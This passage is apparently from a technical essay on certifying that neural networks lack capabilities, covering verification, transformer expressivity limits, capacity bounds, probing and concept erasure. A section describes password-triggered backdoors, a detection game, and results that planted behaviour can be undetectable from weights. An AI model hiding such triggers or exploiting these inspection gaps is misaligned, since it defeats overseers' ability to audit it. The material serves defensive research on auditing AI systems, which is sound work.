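These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. He et al. found a small sufficient set of heads for every model and task they audited. Adolfi et al. call their work preliminary and suggest that workable methods will have to use extra knowledge about a network's structure. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies network verification methods to find circuits with provable guarantees.

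Verification is also closer to what a certificate of absence requires. A verifier determines whether any input in a given set produces a given kind of output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

The check is difficult because each neuron can be either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the check is quick. But three layers of 64 neurons, the size of the racing drone's controller, have $2^{192}$ possible patterns, or about $6\times10^{57}$. Verifiers can often discard huge numbers of patterns at once, which is why proofs of inability exist for some small networks.

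An inspector with a faster verifier would still have to specify what to verify. Standard verifiers check simple conditions on numbers, such as "the left motor's output exceeds the right motor's". "The output is working code" and "the output is a plan" are not conditions of that kind.

### Does Rice's theorem make the question unanswerable?

Some critics of interpretability make a more sweeping argument, based on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Being able to write code seems to be one, so the critics conclude that no inspection method could ever guarantee its absence.

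The theorem concerns programs with no limit on running time or memory. A fixed network that takes at most 1,000 tokens and produces a bounded output has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could run it on all of them and record the results. With $10^{5000}$ inputs nobody ever will, but the obstacle is then the amount of computation, which a clever argument can sometimes avoid.

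The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. No procedure works for all programs, but a program consisting of the single instruction "stop" will clearly never write code. An inspector needs only a method that works on the network at hand, and can decline to issue a certificate if the method fails.

The argument is stronger when the network runs in a loop with outside memory, as AI agents do. If the memory can grow without limit, such a system may be able to run any program. Suppose it runs a program stored in its memory and writes code only if that program stops. To determine whether the system will ever write code, an inspector would have to determine whether the program stops, and no procedure can do that for every program.

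A certificate can avoid this by stating limits. If it covers only runs of up to a million steps and a terabyte of memory, the system is finite again, though it has vastly more possible histories than there are prompts.

I think the loop matters more for a different reason.

When a network uses external memory, a capability may come from the memory rather than the network. A very simple machine that only reads a symbol, looks up a rule and writes another symbol can run a planning program stored in its memory. An inspector could therefore correctly find that the network has no mechanism for planning, even though the whole system can plan. A certificate must specify whether it covers the network alone or the whole system.

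### Capabilities that someone has hidden

So far the difficulty has come only from the network's complexity, but a developer might also have locked a capability behind a password. Researchers call a hidden response to a secret trigger a backdoor.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work out when a defender can detect one. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, for functions that answer yes or no:

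1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, by drawing an input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

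The defender gets a complete description of the function but never sees both versions. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could too easily insert a backdoor that no defender could detect.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is, for large classes,

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender can be almost certain of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

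Rarer triggers are easier to catch because of how the defender tests a suspicious input. The defender looks at how the function answers a small sample of ordinary inputs, predicts from them how it should answer the suspicious one, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. When the trigger is rare, the samples almost never include altered answers, so they show how the original function behaves. If the class of functions is very flexible, though, the ordinary answers give little indication of what the answer to the suspicious input should be.

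A rough calculation suggests that this condition is easy to meet. The VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe a function in the class. For a network the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 873 million weights of 32 bits each, this limit is about 28 billion. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random string begins with a given three-token password with probability $10^{-15}$. If the attacker altered only the answers to strings that begin with the password, $d\,\varepsilon$ would be at most about 0.00003, and a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win.

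For defenders with limited computing power, whether a defense exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defense exists if a fast method can learn any function in the class from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defense takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast defense works for the class of all moderate-sized logic circuits, like those in a computer chip. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no fast defense works for every network.

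The game is also easier for the defender than an inspection would be, because the defender sees the suspicious input. The drone inspector has only the network and must decide before anyone has typed the password. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that nobody can efficiently find some kinds of planted behavior from a network's full set of weights alone.

This doesn't apply to every network, since somebody has to plant the behavior deliberately, and ordinary training may never produce anything like it. But an inspector can't always tell from the weights alone whether somebody has planted it. A certificate would have to state the assumption that nobody did, and the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as the company's training records. The company could also check suspicious inputs while the drone is in use, when defense is easier.

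## Proofs that a network cannot do something

Researchers have sometimes proved that a network lacks a capability. In the best-known early example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied in 1969 which functions particular kinds of network can and cannot represent. According to Barez and colleagues, Minsky and Papert's results contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research.

A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. It can't compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To get all four cases right, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$ would have to meet these conditions:

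| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | $b\le 0$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $w_1+b>0$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $w_2+b>0$ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | $w_1+w_2+b\le 0$ |

Adding the top and bottom conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$. Adding the middle two gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. Both can't be true, so no such weights exist.

The proof covers every way of training the perceptron, because training can only change $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. The best possible success rate is 75%, since a perceptron can get any three of the four cases right but never all four. Adding two neurons removes this limit. One outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, the other outputs 1 when both are, and the original neuron subtracts the second signal from the first. The proof uses only the architecture, so it doesn't require inspecting trained weights, and it rules out only one function.

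### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Similar proofs exist for transformers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) studies transformers that answer immediately after reading their input. These transformers have a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a certain kind of logic circuit can imitate any such transformer. The circuit's gates can count, so a gate might output 1 if at least 10 of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length $n$, but the depth (the longest path from input to output) stays the same. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve.

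The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins the circuits. The gates need to count because attention averages over many positions. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each number in roughly $\log n$ bits, enough to number the input's $n$ positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey related proofs, including one for transformers whose precision doesn't grow with the input. Those transformers stay within a smaller class, AC⁰, whose gates can't count. Making the network wider doesn't help, because extra width only provides more room for intermediate results, as *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains.

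Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that lie outside TC⁰, such as solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, but most of these exclusions depend on unproved conjectures. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The list also includes planning, and the proof that planning is outside TC⁰ doesn't rely on a conjecture. A planning problem gives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with their conditions and effects, and asks whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal. This is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved with only logarithmic memory, and theorists proved in 1965 that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved with logarithmic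 memory.

This result concerns exact answers to planning problems of every size, so the drone inspector can't cite it as proof that the controller cannot plan. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may still solve small problems easily. A network that solved every problem with up to a million actions would still "fail to plan" in this sense. So would the most capable language models when they answer in one pass and, if another common conjecture is true, any program that runs in polynomial time.

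### A task where one pass is no better than guessing

A certificate needs a limit on the success rate, and He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove one. Their task uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a list of $n$ such rearrangements, and the network has to name the single rearrangement that results from doing them all in order. This is easy to do one step at a time. In one pass, for any transformer and any fixed $k$, accuracy on random lists is at most

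$$\frac{1}{60}+n^{-k}$$

once $n$ is large enough. Guessing already gets 1 in 60.

The proof assumes a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$. Separating the two classes was still an open problem in November 2026, according to *Applicative theories can count* (2026).

The conjecture itself only implies that a one-pass transformer fails on some lists. To show that it does no better than guessing on random ones, He, Fan and colleagues disguise the list. Take a list $g_1,\dots,g_n$, choose random rearrangements $h_0,\dots,h_n$, and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1}g_ih_i$. When these are combined, everything in the middle cancels:

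$$(h_0^{-1}g_1h_1)(h_1^{-1}g_2h_2)\cdots(h_{n-1}^{-1}g_nh_n)=h_0^{-1}(g_1\cdots g_n)h_n$$

The new list is completely random, but anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_n$ can recover the original answer from it. If a transformer were even slightly better than guessing on random lists, a circuit could randomize any list in many ways, run the transformer on each version and combine the results into a correct answer. This takes a fixed number of sequential steps, so it would give a TC⁰ circuit that never fails, which the conjecture rules out.

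This limit holds for every setting of the weights, so further training cannot overcome it while the architecture stays the same. Filler text, a restated question or any fixed number of extra passes cannot overcome it either. The limit therefore applies to far more elicitation methods than any experiment could test.

The weakness of this result is that it applies only once $n$ is large enough. He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to give the running result at every position. Transformers with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, with four layers about 30, and with eight layers about 110. If that pattern continued, a 64-layer network could follow several thousand, so the limit might never matter in practice.

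A model may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the limit. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% on this task, even with only four rearrangements. But they did just as badly on two similar tasks that a single pass can in principle solve. The theorem doesn't explain those failures, so further training might fix them.

Some limits need no conjecture at all. If a transformer's precision doesn't grow with the input, its accuracy at telling whether a long string contains an odd number of ones is barely above 50%. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives an unconditional proof for the usual design of language model, on a task that requires one lookup after another. A transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ heads, $d$ numbers per position and $p$ bits per number can't do $L$ such lookups when

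$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

For a tiny transformer with two layers, four heads, 64 numbers per position and 16 bits of precision, the left side is 4,096, so the condition holds only for inputs of at least about $10^{925}$ tokens. The proof is a major advance in theory, but an inspector can't use it to learn anything about a real controller.

### How written steps lift the limit

A language model that writes out its reasoning runs a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens produced by earlier passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute. The table gives their results, along with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, for an input of length $n$.

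| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize, and at most what a computer can do in roughly $n^2$ time |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything any computer can solve |

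Similarly, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with $T$ written steps can simulate any logic circuit of size $T$. These positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that a particular trained network has them.

In the experiments with rearrangements, small transformers that wrote down each running result solved every list of up to 128 rearrangements. When He, Fan and colleagues replaced what the transformers had written with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the level of guessing. Models trained to write down only every second result, or fewer, never rose above that level.

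On mathematics benchmarks, erasing the written reasoning lowered the scores of larger open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop doesn't prove that the models couldn't solve the benchmark problems without written reasoning, because nobody knows how well a single forward pass could do on those problems.

Capping the number of steps a model can write restricts which problems it can solve. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove without relying on any unproved conjecture that raising the cap from $r$ to $r^{1.01}$ steps always makes some new problem solvable, provided $r$ is at least the length of the input. But someone has to enforce the cap. The large model on the quadrotor outputs only the name of a region, so the one-pass limits roughly apply to it in flight, but they would no longer apply if someone let the same weights write at length.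 A certificate that relied on these limits would need a guarantee, perhaps from the hardware, that the model's outputs never return as inputs.

### What size alone can rule out

A network's size also limits how much information its weights can hold. $N$ weights of $b$ bits each have only $2^{Nb}$ possible settings, so they can hold at most $Nb$ bits of information. For example, a controller with 10 million 16-bit weights can hold at most 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes, in them.

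That is enough to prove that a network lacks some capabilities. A list of a million random 256-bit passwords contains 256 million bits, so the controller can't reproduce more than about 63% of it, however it was trained. A prompt could supply only a little of the missing information, since a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry about 16,600 bits.

In experiments, networks store much less than the ceiling. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports two widely used estimates, about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li and about 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) adds that Allen-Zhu and Li found fewer bits per parameter when facts appeared only 100 times in training, and also when weights were stored in 4 bits.

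| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total for 10 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ceiling with 16-bit weights | 16 | 20 MB |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 4.5 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2.5 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1.25 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 0.9 MB |

*Linger and Lose* (2026) uses Allen-Zhu and Li's method on networks with 2.5 million to 50 million parameters, a range that includes the controller. Researchers train each network on invented biographies with random details, so they know exactly how many bits the biographies contain. They provide more bits than the network can store, then calculate from its prediction errors how much it has learned.

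These rates describe what ordinary training achieves, and a better method might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter in a small set of weights added to a language model, and reports its estimates as lower bounds, partly because the training was short. An inspector who wants to prove that a capability is absent needs an upper bound. The certificate would have to use the 20-megabyte figure or state the assumption that nobody stored information in the weights more efficiently than usual.

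Ruling out language or coding by size is harder, because nobody knows how little information they require. Existing models show only that certain sizes are enough. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models with fewer than 10 million parameters that wrote fluent short stories in simple English. This suggests that the controller is large enough for some language, though writing a story is not the same as holding a conversation. That year, researchers at Microsoft reported that a model with 350 million parameters solved 45% of a standard set of short Python problems. Smaller models may match these results by now, and new examples can only lower the sizes known to be enough.

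The argument is much stronger for the 2,084-parameter network that drives the quadrotor's motors. At 32 bits per parameter, it holds about 8 kilobytes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would leave fewer than seven bits per word for spelling, meaning and grammar combined. It is very unlikely that such a network could converse in ordinary English, although this argument does not prove that it couldn't.

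Route planning doesn't necessarily require a large network. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 177 weights, only 11 of them nonzero, that computes the shortest distance from a starting point to every other place on a map. It repeatedly applies the same few weights to pass distances between neighboring places. The motor network has more than enough parameters for this, so its size alone doesn't rule out route planning. To rule it out, an inspector would have to argue from the network's design that it has no map to work on and no way to repeat the calculation.

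### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

None of the proofs so far required anyone to understand a trained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such understanding can help with proofs. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

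Gross and colleagues then worked out how the transformers find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest gets most of the weight, and the head then copies the numbers it attends to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
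|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof avoids running all 16.8 million possible inputs because of how this kind of transformer combines its inputs. If the model is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on more varied sequences made from the same numbers. A proof that a network lacks a capability also needs a single reason that covers many inputs.

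Most of that reduction comes from the architecture, and some comes from the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The more detailed account of the mechanism makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Short proofs that used less of the account guaranteed far less, in some cases only 0.0003%.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must allow for the worst case wherever it lacks an explanation. Each weight matrix in the attention head differs slightly from the simple pattern that Gross and colleagues found in it. These differences largely cancel out in the network, but nobody has a short explanation of why. A proof that approximates each matrix separately must allow for all the differences adding up, so its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in networks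 with more layers.

These proofs show that a network has a capability, but the method could also prove that a network lacks one. The inspector would score failures instead of successes, and assume that every unexplained part of the network helps with the task as much as possible. But the shortest proof in the table leaves a gap of almost 30 percentage points between the guarantee and the network's actual performance. With a gap that size, an inspector couldn't certify that a network solves at most 5% of route puzzles, even if it solves none.

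Later work has extended the method to other tasks, but not to anything like a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, lists two follow-up studies. In one, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a single hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

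### Networks built to be certified

Proofs become much easier when someone designs the network with simple weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 15 small, untrained networks whose weights a language model had written from plain-language descriptions. They certified 12 on every input in a stated range, each in about a minute or less. One needed a correction first because the language model had used the wrong constant, which made every date one day off.

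A proof can cover a huge number of inputs if the weights have the right structure. One network checks card numbers with a standard checksum, and the proof covers all $10^{16}$ possible 16-digit strings. The digits affect the result through running totals alone, and only 145 distinct states can occur, so the proof takes a tenth of a second. Another proof covers a network that checks completed Sudoku grids, of which there are about $2\times10^{77}$, including invalid ones.

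The proofs also hold for the arithmetic that the hardware performs. Computers normally round the results of calculations with fractions, which can invalidate a proof about exact numbers. But most of these networks use only small integers or short binary fractions, so the computer never has to round as long as no sum gets too large. A check with exact integers then also applies to the network as it runs on the hardware.

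Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the shortest-distance network gives the right distance if and only if that distance is at most 4,096. The network stores each place's closeness to the start, which begins at 4,096 and can't go below zero. The researchers checked from the weights how one update works, then proved by induction what any number of updates does on a map of any size. They predicted that on a chain of places five units apart, the network would first fail at the 820th step, and it did.

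Interpretability contributes much to these proofs, but only because the weights are so simple, and training doesn't normally produce weights like these. Each proof also covers a single function. The proof for the card-number network shows that no input can make it output anything except a verdict on a checksum, but it doesn't cover what the network could do after retraining.

Another approach is to use an architecture that stays readable however it is trained. Some researchers train language models with most of their weights set to zero for this reason. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a design that yields a valid circuit of two-input logic gates whatever its parameters. Ordinary networks were about as accurate on the same logic tasks, but only 10–20% of their internal units behaved like logic gates.

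Li and colleagues also prove that their design can represent any function from a fixed number of bits to a yes or no. So unlike the perceptron's architecture, theirs doesn't rule out any such function. An inspector who had read every gate in one of these circuits would still have to work out whether any input leads to a given output, which can be as hard as verifying an ordinary network.

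## Probing experiments and what a failed probe shows

Most trained networks are too large and too irregular for proofs like these, so researchers study them by experiment. The simplest experiment is to train a probe. If a probe finds no trace of a route in the drone network's activations, an inspector might conclude that the network doesn't plan routes. That inference is risky, and a similar inference would have been badly wrong in one well-known case.

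### How a probing study works

Suppose the inspector wants to know whether the drone network represents which way the shortest route to the target begins. Someone labels 10,000 camera frames with the correct direction (left, right or straight ahead). The inspector trains a probe on one layer's activations for 8,000 of the frames, measures its accuracy on the other 2,000 and compares the result with a baseline. The inspector then does the same for other layers.

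A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network.

The baseline matters because some labels are easy to guess. If "straight ahead" is the right label in 70% of frames, a probe with 72% accuracy is barely better than guessing "straight ahead" every time. Researchers often also probe a copy of the network with random weights, to measure how much a probe can read from a network of that design that has learned nothing.

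A low score can mislead too, because the input may not contain the answer. If the camera never shows enough of the surroundings to determine the shortest route, every probe will fail, however good the network is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor (what a few simple inputs already predict) and a ceiling (the best anyone could predict from the whole input):

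$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several studies, then gave them data in which random error played a larger part. The probe's score, the share of variation in the label that it predicted, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still reached about 80% of it. The drop in the probe's score therefore doesn't show that the networks represented the quantity less well.

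### Probes that learn the task themselves

With enough capacity and training data, a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them.

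A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The nonlinear probe did nearly as well on the random labels, so its success on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Shrinking the nonlinear probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real labels.

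Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers paste them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control task shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

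A probe that learns the task itself makes the network look more capable than it is, so an inspector who wants to certify that a capability is absent might wrongly withhold the certificate. A probe that is too weak is more dangerous, because it could lead the inspector to issue a false certificate. The common advice to keep probes simple makes wrongly withheld certificates less likely but false certificates more likely.

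### Othello-GPT, a false negative

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without ever showing it a board or the rules. Given the start of a new game, it predicted an illegal next move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

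To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes did poorly. The best one misclassified 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, but only to 25.4% at best on the untrained network, so they weren't simply learning the rules of Othello themselves.

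In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then went back to linear probes. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Untrained network (Li and colleagues) | Othello-GPT (Li and colleagues) | Othello-GPT (Nanda and colleagues) |
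|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | not tested | 0.4% |

Labeling discs by color or as "mine" and "yours" gives the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. A probe for color has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which is the exclusive-or problem that a single-layer perceptron can't solve. A linear probe for color can therefore fail even when the network has a clear direction for "mine".

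The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations for one square from "yours" toward "mine" and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the push.

A researcher who had tried only linear probes for color would have had respectable evidence that Othello-GPT barely tracks the board. That evidence would have come from thousands of games, with a probe at every layer and a sensible baseline.

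The mistake in the Othello probe's labels was fairly easy to find because the board is an obvious thing to probe for and each square has only three possible states. Someone probing for planning would have to guess which labels match the way the network represents a plan, and a wrong guess could produce the same failed probe as a network that doesn't plan.

### Do the activations contain everything?

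One way to avoid false negatives is to use the strongest probe available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend this, because a better probe gives a closer estimate of how much information the activations hold. But they also show that, in theory, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. If a network gives every sentence different activations, someone with unlimited computing power could work back from the activations to the sentence. The activations $R$ therefore hold exactly as much information about any property $T$ as the sentence $S$ does:

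$$I(T;R)=I(T;S)$$

This also applies to an untrained network, as long as it keeps its inputs distinct. Only a network that merges inputs, as in Mahran's theorem, can lose information in this sense. An inspector using this measure could almost never certify that a large network lacks information about its input.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that a stated class of readers can use. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans in full, but they are no help to a reader who can't decrypt them. For a class of readers $V$, the usable information that activations $X$ give about a label $Y$ is

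$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any reader in $V$ can achieve without the activations, and $H_V(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest error with them. If $V$ contains every possible reader, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and the result of Pimentel and colleagues applies. If $V$ contains only linear readers, the usable information can be zero even when the activations completely determine the label.

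This is closer to what a certificate needs, because it states which readers the claim covers. Xu and colleagues also prove bounds on the error in estimating the quantity from a sample. For linear readers with small weights, and activations and labels scaled to a length of at most 1, one bound guarantees that about 250,000 examples are enough to estimate it to within a tenth of a bit with 95% confidence.

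### A guarantee against every linear reader

The closest thing to a certificate of absence in probing comes from LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear reader can beat a constant guess at a label $Z$ exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every } i.$$

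"Beat" here means to have a lower average penalty, for any convex penalty. Under such a penalty, a reader whose outputs vary around an average never does better than one that always outputs that average.

Equal averages are enough because a linear reader's average output for a class is the same as its output for the class's average activations. The reader therefore does at least as badly on the real inputs as it would if every input were replaced by its class average. If the averages are all equal, those replacements are the same for every class, so the reader can do no better than a constant guess.

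LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Take four camera frames, two with a person in view, and a layer with two activations:

| Frame | Person in view? | Activations before | Activations after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | yes | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | no | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | no | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before erasure, the sign of the first activation shows whether a person is in view. LEACE sets that activation to zero, and both classes then average (0, 0). A linear probe can still put a weight on the second activation, but an equal loss on frame 2 cancels any gain on frame 1.

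The method also works on real activations. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that BERT, an early language model, computes for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict the person's gender no better than by guessing, while the accuracy of a classifier predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

One equation covers infinitely many readers, so nobody has to test them one by one. An inspector could also check the condition in an unedited network by comparing the average activations for frames with and without a person. The result would be a proven claim about all of these readers, apart from the error in estimating the averages.

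But the claim covers only one concept, one layer and one collection of inputs. It also limits the average penalty, not the accuracy. In the example, the linear rule "say there is a person if the second activation is above 1.5" gets three of the four frames right, while a constant guess gets two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about linear scores that rank inputs, and adds that an erased concept can become readable again within groups of inputs that share some other label.

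Othello-GPT illustrates the problem with groups. Suppose the network stored discs only as "mine" and "yours". Over a whole game, black and white discs would each be "mine" about half the time, so the average activations for the two colors would be about the same. The network would roughly meet the LEACE condition for color, even though a linear probe restricted to Black's turns could identify the colors almost perfectly.

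### Other readers can recover what linear readers can't

In the four-frame example, squaring the second activation gives 4 when a person is in view and 1 otherwise. A nonlinear probe can therefore recover the erased concept perfectly.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that after linear erasure of gender, a nonlinear classifier could still identify it with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then erased gender to block one type of nonlinear classifier, but other types still recovered it.

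Research on vision models supports the same conclusion. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that LEACE can leave information that is recoverable with a quadratic probe, which can use squares and products of the activations.

Later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they can make an erased concept linearly readable again. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), erasure cut a linear probe's score from 0.903 to about zero, but the score was back at 0.909 after the next layer's attention step.

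*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a stronger erasure method that brings the accuracy of some nonlinear probes close to chance, but the concept becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions of the activations. *MANCE* (2026) describes other stronger methods, including one that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations toward that probe's decision boundary. A method that works against the probes someone has trained may still fail against others.

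Erasing more information from training data can backfire. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested a method that removes quadratic as well as linear traces of the labels. Networks trained on the edited data learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 passes their loss dropped sharply. Some ended up doing better than networks trained on unedited data, because the erasure had introduced subtler traces of the labels.

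Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent nonlinear probes in general from recovering a concept without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted in the activations.

They also explain that if no reader in a class can beat a constant guess, the network can't use the concept either, provided the class is expressive enough relative to the network. For the drone, the class would have to include everything the later layers can compute and, if the certificate allows further training, everything they could learn to compute within the budget. None of these erasure methods comes with a guarantee for a class that large.

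### Readable information is not yet a capability

A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

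| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
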